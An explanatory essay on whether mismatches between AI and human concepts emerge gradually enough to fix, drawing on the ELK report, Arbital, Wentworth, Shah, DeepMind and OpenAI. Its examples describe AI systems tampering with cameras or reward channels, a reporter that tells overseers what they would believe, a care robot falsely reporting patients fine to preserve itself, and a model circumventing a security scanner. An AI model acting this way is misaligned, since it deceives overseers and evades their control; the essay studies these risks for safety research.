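# Do mismatches between AI and human concepts appear gradually enough to correct?

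## What is a mismatch between AI and human concepts, and what would make it correctable in time?

In AI research, an ontology is the set of concepts a person or AI system uses to represent the world. A physicist's ontology includes quarks, for example, while a toddler's includes dogs and cups. A world model is the internal representation a system uses to predict what will happen, and it is expressed in the concepts of some ontology. An ontology mismatch is a difference between the AI's concepts and ours that makes one of our concepts hard to find in the AI's world model, or makes the AI's version of it refer to different things.

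Mismatches matter because people use human concepts to state goals and instructions, such as "keep the patient safe" or "leave the customer's money alone." If a system categorizes the world differently, it may apply those words to things nobody intended. Some safety plans rely on developers noticing mismatches while they are small and fixing them one by one. Others account for mismatches that appear suddenly or stay hidden until the system is very capable.

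### A goal that loses its definition

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an agent whose programmers write its goal by hand as a utility function. This function gives a number to every state of the world the agent can represent, with higher numbers for better states. When the agent replaces its world model with a more accurate one, its utility function still refers to states of the old model, which the agent no longer believes in. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent cannot tell good outcomes from bad ones until it translates its goal to fit the new model.

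His example is an agent taught classical physics that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal is easy to define in terms of atoms. If the agent is then given a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all.

One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, which stay the same whatever the agent comes to believe. AIXI, a theoretical agent with enormous computing power, does this by maximising the values in its reward channel. De Blanc rejects this approach because the builders care about changes in the world, a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal.

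De Blanc instead translates the new model's states into the old model's. A function U gives a value to each state of the old model, O₀, and he looks for a map φ from the new model, O₁, back to O₀. Applying φ and then U gives a value to every state of O₁. The map can be probabilistic, so that one new state corresponds to a mixture of old ones. To choose φ, he pairs it with a map in the other direction and scores the pair by how well each model can stand in for the other. Translating a state of O₁ into O₀, predicting the result of an action there, and translating that result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting it directly in O₁. The same should hold in the other direction, and for what the sensors would show. He measures each gap as a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another), adds up the gaps, and searches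 for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

In the test case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the search matched each old end with the same end of the new corridor and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old inner cells (0.503 and 0.496). The translated goal gives a value of 1 to the right-hand cell and 0 to the rest, which is surely what the programmers wanted. If they had instead wanted the agent in the second cell from the left, the same numbers would give full value to the new second cell and about half to the new third cell, which the programmers never considered.

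De Blanc called the method ad hoc and intractable for large ontologies. It also needs both models in a human-readable form, which *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, treats as a separate difficulty. Ontology identification is the task of finding which parts of an AI's world model correspond to given human concepts. For example, an agent's only goal might be to make diamond, measured by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. We might not know what our universe is ultimately made of, and so not know what diamonds really are. Or we might know what they are and still be unable to find them in the agent's model.

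### The SmartVault

Modern AI systems learn their world models through gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numerical weights step by step to reduce its errors. This produces whatever internal representation happens to predict well, rather than one written by hand. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), usually called "the ELK report", moved the problem into this setting. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wrote it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

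"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond and is controlled by an AI. The main part of the AI is a predictor, which takes the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge predicted videos, and the system carries out whichever actions lead to a video that people would judge good. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so when a sequence ends with a diamond on camera, people may not be able to tell whether it stopped a robber or tampered with the camera.

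The predictor has to represent tampering somehow if it is to predict the video correctly when tampering occurs. To get at that information, the developers add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. They train it on cases simple enough for a person to be sure of the answer.

Now give the two sides different ontologies. The predictor has a variable for every position (x, y, z), and its value is whatever occupies that position. The human has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". Translating is easy enough here: go through the positions, find the diamond, and look up which of the human's options covers those coordinates. A reporter that does this is a direct translator. But a reporter could also ignore the positions, take the predicted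 video, work out what a person watching it would believe, and give that as its answer. That is a human simulator. Asked whether the diamond is in the room, the two behave like this:

| Situation | Diamond's position in the predictor | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | On the pedestal | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft | Outside the vault | Empty pedestal | No | No |
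| Theft behind a tampered camera | Outside the vault | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can confidently label only the ordinary day and the clumsy theft, so the training data can cover only those cases. The two reporters give identical answers on them and get identical scores, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious reason for gradient descent to find the honest reporter. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, which copies them and so scores better than the honest reporter on those examples.

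### Which mismatches are likely?

The mismatch between positions and rooms is mild, since a few lines of code would translate between them. The ELK report describes harder ones. An AI might think in terms of a lower level of physics than we do, such as atoms where people think of rigid bodies, or vibrating strings where people use the standard model. Christiano and colleagues consider this a useful mental picture but not very likely. If it did happen, they expect people would have an unusually good chance of keeping up through ordinary science, by tracing how the lower-level structures implement the familiar ones.

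An AI might also use higher-level abstractions that people lack. Their example is a system that forecasts the distant future from alien principles about memes and sociology, without referring to what any individual wants or believes. The system could still predict what individuals will say, which is what a human simulator needs.

They worry most, by far, about a "messy" mismatch, one that does not fit neatly above or below our concepts and that a person might not recognise as a set of abstractions. Heuristics about how to think might be mixed up with beliefs about the world, or the system might reason directly over a mass of correlations with no hierarchy. They point to the large language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognise some structures but much remained unrecognisable.

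Very little of this has been measured. The ELK report attaches no probability to a messy mismatch, and it also calls plausible the optimistic story that models mostly think in concepts like ours. It leaves open whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the problem that remained. The kind of mismatch it treats as most worrying is also the hardest to describe, which makes it difficult to test for.

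A concept that is missing from the human list may be easier to identify. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) study the contradiction that arises when an unrecorded concept links known concepts in ways the existing ontology cannot make consistent. They report detecting such contradictions in the internal representations of foundation models (large general-purpose networks), in both language and vision tasks. Adding the missing concept to an interpretable model rearranged its other concepts and brought human and machine reasoning closer together. This is encouraging for gaps of this kind, but a messy mismatch may not be caused by a missing concept.

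### Representations, boundaries and goals

People often use "mismatch" for three different situations, and they call for different responses.

The AI may merely represent the world differently from people, as the SmartVault AI does with its grid of positions. Another example in the ELK report is an AI that models flu viruses while its overseers still blame miasma, or bad air. This difference does no harm in itself. Christiano and colleagues accept that an AI may describe events beyond human understanding as chance, as long as it correctly answers plain questions about things people do understand.

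Trouble starts when the AI's version of a concept covers different things from the human version in some cases. Arbital's example is carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and forms the same chemical bonds. An agent that redefines carbon in terms of nuclei must decide whether carbon-14 counts, and the old definition does not settle the question. The article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, once we think of minds as collections of parts and find that chimpanzees have some of them. Other cases are clear-cut. If a poisoner makes ten party guests ill, the overseers may well infer miasma, and an AI that agrees with them has applied the word to something it plainly should not cover.

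An AI could also have our concept, with the same boundaries, but have goals that don't use it. According to Arbital, an agent rewarded for pictures of diamonds on its webcam will seize control of the webcam and show itself pictures. Such an agent might still have an excellent concept of diamond, since it would need one to make the pictures convincing.

Only a wrong boundary or a wrong goal causes harm, and each needs a different fix. To fix a boundary, developers need examples of disputed cases, and someone has to decide where the boundary should be. For "person", that is a moral question that can't be settled by engineering. More examples won't fix a wrong goal, because the AI already classifies them correctly. Developers instead have to change what the system pursues, by connecting its reward or its choice of plans to the concept it already has.

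The SmartVault example combines three mismatches, which may be why it confuses people. The grid of positions is arranged unlike human concepts, but it is harmless. The human simulator has a wrong boundary, because its "in the room" includes cases where a person would only think the diamond was there. The planner has a wrong goal, because it picks actions by how the video looks even when the predictor represents the theft. Replacing the human simulator with a direct translator and showing its answers to the human judges would fix both faults and leave the grid unchanged. So finding that an AI's concepts are arranged differently from ours does not by itself show any danger. Nor can we conclude that a network acts on a human concept just because the concept is found inside it.

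### Five conditions for correcting a mismatch in time

In most technical fields people build something, see what goes wrong, change it and try again. John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that if this loop works for AI alignment we probably survive, so the worlds that deserve attention are those in which it breaks. "Gradual enough to correct" amounts to a claim that the loop will work for concepts, and the claim has five parts:

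1. Early start. The mismatch appears while the system is still too weak to do serious harm.
2. Small steps. Each gain in capability shifts the concept only a little, so that the last fix still mostly applies.
3. Visibility. Developers can see the mismatch, either in behaviour or by looking inside the system.
4. Repair. Developers can remove the mismatch itself and not only its symptoms.
5. Warning time. The interval between the first sign that developers could see and the point of possible serious harm is long enough for the repair.

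Even some people who worry a great deal about mismatches think they could start early. Arbital argues that a realistic diamond-making agent should run into the ontology identification problem long before it formulates any new physics, because it will find a more efficient way to represent diamonds much sooner than it discovers something new about what diamonds are. Nobody had observed this, but the argument suggests that weak systems could show the problem.

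Correcting mismatches in small steps fails if capabilities jump. Wentworth mentions this possibility ("fast takeoff") but does not count it among the most robust ways for the loop to break. He worries more about hidden problems. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the software fails silently while the dashboard improves. He thinks training an AI on human approval works in much the same way. Problems can also stay hidden because nobody asks about them. In another of his examples, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator for the garage, and nobody thinks to check whether the design can easily be turned into a bomb.

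Human and AI concepts are both hard to observe. *Alignment Games* (2026), which proposes a framework for repairing misunderstandings between people and AI systems that work together, notes that a person's words and actions only partly reveal their concepts. An AI's explanations may not faithfully reflect its internal processing.

Developers can notice a problem and still fail to fix it. Wentworth thinks one of the likelier failures is that an organisation tries to train a problem away and only makes it harder to notice. In the SmartVault example, each time the overseers correct a false answer, the reporter may become a better translator or a better model of what the overseers can catch.

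Warning time depends on how fast the evidence comes in as well as on how fast the AI improves. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. A test would have had to run for decades, at large scale, to show the harm.

Lead did its damage very gradually, but this didn't help people correct the problem, because nobody could see the harm in a laboratory. A sudden change in a small research model may not be very dangerous if its developers notice it within a week and have a year to deal with it. Anyone who argues that gradual change can be corrected safely must therefore also show that people can see the mismatch, can repair it, and will have enough warning to do so.

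### Typical-case and worst-case reasoning

Typical-case reasoning means planning for the mismatches likely to occur in the systems people actually build. It assumes that all five conditions will usually hold. Some of its defenders rely on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different learners of the same world arrive at much the same concepts.

Worst-case reasoning requires a method to work for every mismatch that nobody can rule out, however unlikely, so the method can't assume any of the five. The ELK report uses this approach, partly out of concern that a strategy could fail soon after AI passes human level. It describes a game in which one player proposes a training strategy and another looks for a coherent situation in which it would fail. One such situation is enough to reject the strategy.

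This need not be a prediction of disaster. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes believing that things will go badly from choosing to work on the cases where they do. A cryptographer can assume there is an eavesdropper on every line without believing it, because a method that is secure under that assumption will also work when nobody is listening. Similarly, a worst-case researcher can agree that most mismatches will appear early and be small.

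There is still disagreement about how much rare cases matter. The same essay notes that gradient descent is not optimizing for harm, so if only a small fraction of the models that training could produce have a dangerous flaw, the risk is correspondingly small. But a misaligned AI that searches for actions its overseers will miss can find them even if they are a tiny share of all possible actions. The SmartVault's planner also searches, without any ill intent, for action sequences whose videos people will like, and it may find even a small gap between "the diamond is safe" and "the diamond looks safe".

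## Why do some researchers expect mismatches to appear early and in small steps?

Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at UC Berkeley, was optimistic about the risks of advanced AI mainly because he expected people to see problems in advance and fix them. In an August 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts, *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he estimated a 90% or so chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if longtermists (people who give priority to the far future) did nothing more to prevent it. He called the number extremely rough. A few months later he summarised this interview and three others in his Alignment Newsletter, under the title "Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists".

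The issue and its comment thread contain much of the case for gradual mismatches and some of the best objections to it. The case has four independent arguments, which concern the world, the training data, the order in which systems fail, and the interests of developers.

### A shared world and shared limits

The natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the idea that good concepts are useful because of how the world is structured. Trees, for example, recur all over the planet, and a learner that ignores this pattern has to work out every trunk and branch from scratch. One commenter on the Alignment Newsletter thought that even aliens would pick out the same cluster if they paid attention, and that a mind need not resemble ours to notice the patterns of behaviour we call anger and sadness. Shah agreed. If the hypothesis is right, separately trained networks should end up with similar representations,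 and some experiments suggest that they do.

Shah also argued that if a better concept than ours exists for some purpose, we presumably don't have it because we lacked the data, computing power or reasoning to find it. An AI of roughly our ability would lack them too. He therefore expected AI systems to use concepts people can understand until they were well past human level, at "(say) 10x more intelligent than us", and to find better, alien concepts only after that. Nobody has a scale for measuring "10x", so this is best read as a claim that understandable concepts come first and alien ones later. The AIs at the 10x level, whose thinking people could still follow, would then supervise still stronger systems. Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks, has a similar view.

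Donald Hobson objected that Shah was treating concepts as points on a line from worse to better, so that any system going from subhuman to superhuman must pass through ours. If many ways of dividing up the world predict equally well, an AI could reach human-level performance with concepts that are no better than ours and look nothing like them. Hobson pointed to image classifiers that did about as well as people on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but made mistakes that didn't closely resemble human ones. He granted that some were understandable, such as taking a dark shiny stone for a sea lion. Shah replied that these networks were far worse than people at other visual tasks, and that their simple concepts, such as edges and curves, were recognisable. He thought their strange complex concepts were bad ones that were good enough for ImageNet because it is so narrow.

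Hobson suggested comparing the strange concepts with those of small children, who have also had less to learn from. If the strange concepts are merely poor, children should have similar ones. If children's concepts are quite different, more than one set of concepts must be available at the same level of ability.

Richard Ngo accepted the argument for concepts like trees but not for concepts like betrayal. He argued that what counts as betrayal depends on how human minds work, and that most of what people value is a high-level concept of this sort. Shah answered that early AI systems will have to deal with people, so they will have a reason to learn what betrayal is.

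Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI concepts to be alien where it matters, took Ngo's point further in a comment on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). He wouldn't be surprised to find electrons in an AI's world model. He expects larger differences in concepts about what one can do with things, and the largest in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. His example is "easy to understand", since easiness isn't a feature of the environment. An AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort, so it might sort problems by which of several methods solves them. He thinks human values also depend heavily on the thinker's own workings, as does corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it.

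Another commenter replied that an AI can't predict people well without modelling what goes on inside them, so it will probably represent their values fairly explicitly. That seems plausible, but the commenter saw little reason to expect these representations to shape the AI's own goals.

If Yudkowsky's objection is right, developers could check hundreds of concepts like "tree" and "electron", find that the AI's versions all match human ones, and still learn very little about whether its concepts of "consent" or "harm" match too.

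The argument from shared limits is also a better reason to think mismatches will be rare than to think they will appear early. If a lack of data and computing power keeps AI concepts close to ours, the concepts should drift apart once AI has far more of both than we do. A mistake would do the most harm then, and Shah's answer for that stage depends on the 10x systems being trustworthy supervisors.

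### Starting from human text

Language models first learn to predict the next word in human writing, a stage called pretraining. Human concepts are probably the most efficient way to predict human writing, as even Hobson conceded. So by the end of pretraining, a model should have something close to our concepts of "patient" and "theft". Later training changes the model's weights a little at a time. If its concepts also change gradually, any mismatch with ours starts near zero and grows slowly, so developers have many chances to notice it.

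The inference from gradual changes in weights to gradual changes in concepts needs evidence, because many small changes in weights could still produce a sudden change in what a model does. A model can also know how people use a word without being guided by it, as with the human simulator. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* compared an AI assistant to an actor playing Abraham Lincoln, who behaves much like Lincoln on the film set but quite differently at home with his family.

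Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, raises a more practical worry in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He describes two main ways developers now train models to behave well. They can reward good behaviour directly, or they can build on what the model learned from its pretraining data, which is close to the argument above. He says the second approach doesn't hold up well under further optimisation. A model that starts out with generally decent thoughts can, after enough training on very hard objectives, learn to bend them towards whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another developer's model.

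If that is what happened, human text did give the model a good starting point, and training then moved it away. The model may also keep using the same words as its concepts change. For example, it might still talk about permission and honesty but have learned to apply both words more loosely when a task is difficult. That drift would be gradual and easy to miss.

### Clumsy failures before subtle ones

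It takes more skill to steal a diamond and tamper with the camera to hide the theft than to steal it in full view. An AI system with a faulty concept of "safe" should therefore make visible mistakes before it learns to hide them. Developers would then see the flaw in weaker systems, while the damage was still small.

Shah gave the example of a robot that cares for elderly people and, to preserve its own existence, reports that all its patients are fine, until one dies and people find out why. He expected something like this to make the danger obvious long before a catastrophe. Paul Christiano, another of the four researchers in the Alignment Newsletter, said that if he changed his mind about AI risk, it would mainly be because of evidence from more powerful systems, such as an AI that turned against its operators without causing a catastrophe.

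A recent case is a fairly good example of the cycle of detection and correction that optimists hope for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for long periods. During limited use inside the company, staff saw it get around restrictions in ways their tests had not covered. They paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

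But previous models had stopped and returned to the user when they ran into such restrictions. They weren't persistent enough to show developers an earlier, clumsier version of the problem. The case also provides little evidence about concepts. In one incident the model said openly that it was circumventing a security scanner, so it evidently understood what the scanner was for.

Clumsy failures come first only if weaker systems have the same flaw and encounter situations in which it matters. Some flaws may matter only in situations that weaker systems never encounter. For example, a system might have a strange idea of what counts as a person that makes no difference until it can build things that may or may not be people.

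People also have to notice the failure. A commenter called FactorialCode gave the example of generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator. Researchers worked on making the pictures look good, and for some time didn't notice that the networks were leaving out whole categories of picture. Shah guessed that researchers knew about the problem within two years, which is soon enough for an image generator, although it took longer to become common knowledge.

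### Who would sell a system that misunderstands its users?

An assistant that misreads its customers is a bad product, so developers have commercial reasons to fix it. Shah put this more broadly: "nobody wants to build unaligned AI", meaning AI that doesn't do what its builders intend. He was also less worried than most about companies cutting corners to win a race. A developer that goes a little faster gains a little more power but slightly raises the risk of extinction for everyone, including itself, which seems like a bad trade. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, an essay prompted by Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, similarly predicts that society as a whole will give the problem nearly the attention it deserves.

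Shah thought the likely crux was whether machine-learning researchers would solve the problems or apply patches that fail on stronger systems. FactorialCode expected patches, and cited the official report on the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian. On FactorialCode's reading, the car's software couldn't tell safe situations from unsafe ones well enough, and the engineers added a workaround when they should have fixed that. Shah had also said that if hospitals let algorithms with complicated reward functions make decisions about drugs, he would expect even the AI of the time to fail in a way that made the risks obvious. FactorialCode replied that an algorithm for allotting extra medical care had already made poor decisions for many patients because its objective was badly specified, and that Shah evidently hadn't heard of it. Shah then revised his view of what would make a warning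 useful. Researchers would have to believe that AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities) was near, and see a system cause harm "deliberately", knowing that people didn't want it to.

That condition is much more demanding, and an ontology mismatch might never meet it. A system that applies "harm" to the wrong cases may cause damage without representing the damage as something people would object to.

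Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted that even clear warnings would be enough. He pointed out that many energy companies played down warnings about the future effects of their products, and that AI companies will also be making huge profits. Shah replied that climate change does little personal harm to the head of an energy company, while an AI catastrophe would kill the head of an AI company along with everyone else. But he admitted that this only helps if everyone recognises the risk, and that recent conversations had made him less optimistic about races.

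Customers also complain only about the errors they notice, so they would rate a human simulator highly. Commercial pressure is therefore strongest on mismatches that are already easy to see and does little to meet the third of the five conditions, visibility.

### What Google DeepMind assumes

Shah later joined Google DeepMind and became first author of a long account of its safety strategy, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. In it, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list "approximate continuity" among their five core assumptions. They expect general AI capabilities to improve fairly smoothly and predictably, without large jumps, relative to computing power, research effort and data. They deliberately don't assume smooth progress over calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, research effort and capabilities could both grow explosively without violating the assumption.

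The assumption lets the company test its safety methods on current systems, find where those methods fail as capabilities improve, and prepare for the next few steps in scale. Worst-case reasoning would instead require methods that work on an arbitrarily capable system. The strategy can tolerate some surprises, as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general. If a model suddenly becomes good at one narrow thing, its other weaknesses will probably still limit what it can do.

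Shah and colleagues support this partly with history, since large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are trying hard to improve. They also cite studies of how well researchers can predict a large model's scores from smaller models. One study predicted average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power. Another was off by as much as 20 points on broad tests when extrapolating across a tenfold increase in computing power, which is a large error for safety planning.

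Scores on single tasks are less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases of a model going from guesswork to over 90% accuracy in one step. Their two examples are GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a test called Hindsight Neglect, and each involved a roughly tenfold or greater increase in training computation. Some apparent jumps also disappear if the scoring gives credit for near misses. But Shah and colleagues admit that researchers may choose the more lenient scoring only after a jump has surprised them, and that people often care about the all-or-nothing result.

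All this evidence concerns how well systems perform, and the assumption doesn't directly cover their concepts. Two models can get the same score and still disagree about cases the test leaves out. The boundary of a concept could move a long way between one model and the next while the score rises by only a point. Smooth progress in capabilities implies small conceptual steps only if concepts change no faster than capabilities do. Shah and colleagues include newly learned concepts in the scope of their strategy, but they don't argue for this premise.

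Measuring progress against research effort leaves out calendar time, so progress could stay perfectly smooth by that measure while the weeks available for fixing anything run out. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, credits AI self-improvement for the recent leap in its models' capabilities. Shah and colleagues accept that time could run short, and expect that AI will have to do part of the safety work.

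### What OpenAI learns from releasing models

OpenAI's argument depends more on releasing systems to the public. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* had already argued that a gradual transition to AGI was better than a sudden one, because people could adapt and work out what they wanted while the stakes were low. *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, describes a change in how OpenAI expected AGI to arrive. The company had once pictured it arriving in a single moment, which is why it initially held back GPT-2, a weak model by later standards. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In such a world, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

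The same page warns against assuming "alignment by default", because lessons from earlier models may not carry over to new ones. The second condition might therefore fail for mismatches, and a fix for one system might not work on the next.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he also complained that the page subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligent AI, gives one contributor's opinion and points out that continuous progress need not be slow. Being able to predict a transformation doesn't make it manageable, and OpenAI itself expected one to start within a few years and make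 the world more different from today's than today's is from the 1500s.

OpenAI's tone changed during 2026. In July it still concluded that its trouble with the long-running model had reinforced the value of iterative deployment. In September Pachocki wrote that the next few years would probably bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones, and that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He also said that nobody can assume an AI generalises from human principles as a person would. His "jumps" would happen over years, so they don't contradict continuity in Google DeepMind's sense, but they would give developers less opportunity to learn from mistakes.

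By the end of November OpenAI wanted firmer rules. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, it proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI would still learn from each system before building the next, but it would also have to show that applying those lessons had worked.

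### Trusting the concepts without trusting the corrections

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, John Wentworth looks for the smallest change in his own beliefs that would give him Yudkowsky's view of AI. His best guess is that he would have to give up the natural abstraction hypothesis. If the hypothesis basically fails, he thinks a 99% chance of doom is reasonable, because human instructions would either have no faithful translation into the AI's terms or have one so long that developers would need extraordinary precision to instil it. He expects most human concepts to translate well into a strong AI's ontology, and puts "maybe about 10-20%" on Yudkowsky being basically right that they won't.

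Wentworth is fairly optimistic about concepts, but he doesn't expect developers to get the result they want by training an AI, looking at what went wrong and training it again. Yudkowsky doubted that machine learning could reliably point an AI in the direction its builders intended, even with a good translation available. Wentworth replied that he didn't expect it to either, and that he generally placed his hopes in other approaches.

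He explained part of his reasoning in the comments on the Alignment Newsletter. He broadly agreed that if capability doesn't suddenly run away, developers can iterate and things will probably be all right. But he expected early AGI to gain some kind of decisive advantage, after which nobody could iterate. He also wanted to point an AI directly at its own concept of human values, because training it to follow instructions gives it only a proxy for those values, and he expected proxies to break down.

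Shah doubted that a perfect pointer exists. He thought a learned proxy could be good enough that the AI would not try to kill anyone and would let people correct it. He also thought people could improve the proxy, with help from other AI systems, as the AI became more capable. He accepted that errors in the proxy could lead to bad outcomes if someone magically scaled the AI up a lot at once.

Shah expects sufficiently advanced AI to have alien concepts, but he is optimistic because he trusts gradual correction. Wentworth expects most concepts to stay translatable and doesn't rely on correction. Shah's optimism depends heavily on the pace of change. He put the chance of doom at 70% if progress turned out to be discontinuous, though he was even less confident in this number than in his others. In that case, he said, his arguments about early warnings, human-like concepts and cautious developers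 would all be quite weak.

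## Why do others plan for a mismatch that appears late, suddenly or not at all?

Shah's optimism depended heavily on AI progress being continuous, but most of the arguments for a late or hidden mismatch work just as well if capabilities improve smoothly. An AI could have the same faulty concept all along, and people might see no sign of it until the system could do things they couldn't check.

### Two reporters with the same score

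In the SmartVault example, the direct translator and the human simulator get the same score on every question people can check, so the training data can't favour either. A test made of new checkable questions can't distinguish them either.

The same is true of probabilities, because an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose a developer starts out thinking the two reporters are equally likely, then sees a million correct answers that both would have given. The developer should still think they are equally likely. Those answers do rule out many other reporters, such as one that guesses, so the developer can rightly be much more confident of having one of these two, but they don't help settle which one, the question that matters most here.

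An obvious remedy is to find harder questions with reliable answers. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault's machinery and try to fool the people watching. The operator knows what happened, so they can label cases that the observers get wrong. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of three and uses one of them. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and wrongly concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that copies the observer then gives the wrong answer and is penalized.

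But a reporter that simulates an unusually thorough person, who checks all hundred weaknesses, is not penalized. It will still miss tampering that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows. The better labels make the reporter more useful, but they also mean that its first visible mistake comes in a more capable system, where it will probably do more harm.

The argument doesn't show which reporter training would actually produce. Gradient descent may be more likely to produce one reporter than another even if both score equally well. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, because the predictor already understands the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. But they have no argument that this must happen. They also looked for ways to favour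 the honest reporter based on its structure rather than its answers, and made enough progress that they were no longer sure the problem was fundamental. The indistinguishability argument is therefore a strong reply to people who cite good test scores, but a much weaker one to people who have independent evidence about what networks tend to learn.

### How search finds the exceptions

Suppose an AI's concept of "harmless" has a 99.9% chance of agreeing with ours on each option, independently of the others. The AI compares n options, discards those it classes as harmful, and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose also that the options we disagree about always score higher than the rest. The AI will then choose one of them whenever the n options include any. The chance that they include none is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance that the AI chooses an option we disagree about is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

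| Options compared | Chance of choosing a disagreement, at 99.9% agreement | The same, at 99.99% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% |

A mismatch can appear late even if the AI's concept never changes. The concept is the same in every row of the middle column, but the system looks nearly flawless when it compares ten options and fails almost every time when it compares 10,000.

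The right-hand column shows the results if developers repair nine in ten disagreements. This helps a great deal at any given level of search, but comparing ten times as many options undoes the gain. To keep the chance below 1% with 10,000 options, the AI would have to agree with us on about 999,999 options in a million. Ordinary testing is also a poor way to find the problem, because a developer who checks 300 options at random has a 74% chance of seeing no disagreement.

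The most important assumption is that the options the AI and humans classify differently will score highest. There is some reason to expect this, because a rule against harm excludes options that would otherwise do well, and any that the AI's version of the rule fails to exclude keep their advantage. For example, a sales plan that misleads customers may well beat the honest plans if the AI doesn't class it as misleading.

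But the advantage could be small or absent. If an option's score is unrelated to whether we disagree about it, the AI picks a disagreement 0.1% of the time, however many options it compares. If scores follow a bell curve and disagreements score one standard deviation higher on average, the chance is under 2% with 1,000 options and about 3% with 10,000. It still rises as the AI compares more options, but slowly enough that developers might anticipate the problem.

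Disagreements may also cluster in certain kinds of task. If they all occur in one kind out of a thousand, the other 999 are safe no matter how hard the AI searches. Developers can also limit the search or have a person review the chosen option, although a review helps only if the reviewer can recognise the problem.

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* points out that when an AI means harm and searches for actions its overseers will miss, blocking some of those actions achieves little, because the AI will use another. Anyone who thinks things will be fine has to argue that nothing is selecting for bad actions, that there are none, or that they are too hard to find. If an AI has no bad intentions, the risk depends on how strongly its scores favour the exceptions, which will differ from task to task and which people could measure.

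### Learning faster than people can follow

In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues chose to focus on the worst case mainly because of timing. They fear that a method could fail soon after AI passes human level, and they think it may be hard to study such a failure, or to get a clear warning of it, until the danger is close. Both problems get worse if progress is fast.

They argue that people's understanding may fall behind because people and AI systems learn in different ways. People improve their picture of the world by doing experiments, hearing arguments and making changes they understand, while gradient descent makes whatever changes reduce the error. There is no particular reason for these two processes to learn the same things equally easily. Their example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A future version that could explain why a protein folds as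 it does might be much more expensive to train than one that only predicts the shape.

This is a problem for the idea that AI assistants could do science on our behalf and keep us informed. Training the assistants might take far more computing power than training the system they are supposed to explain. A careful developer would then have to either fall behind its competitors or use a system it doesn't understand. So Christiano and colleagues look for methods that need only a little more computing power than the unsafe version.

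They also consider having people adopt the best available model of the world directly. A search would find the changes to the human model that let people make the best predictions. In the worst case, the best model has no concepts like "diamond" or "robber". People using it could predict what the camera will show, but they couldn't say whether anyone had stolen the diamond.

All of this could happen gradually. The gap between what the AI has learned and what people understand could widen a little every month while the AI's predictions kept improving.

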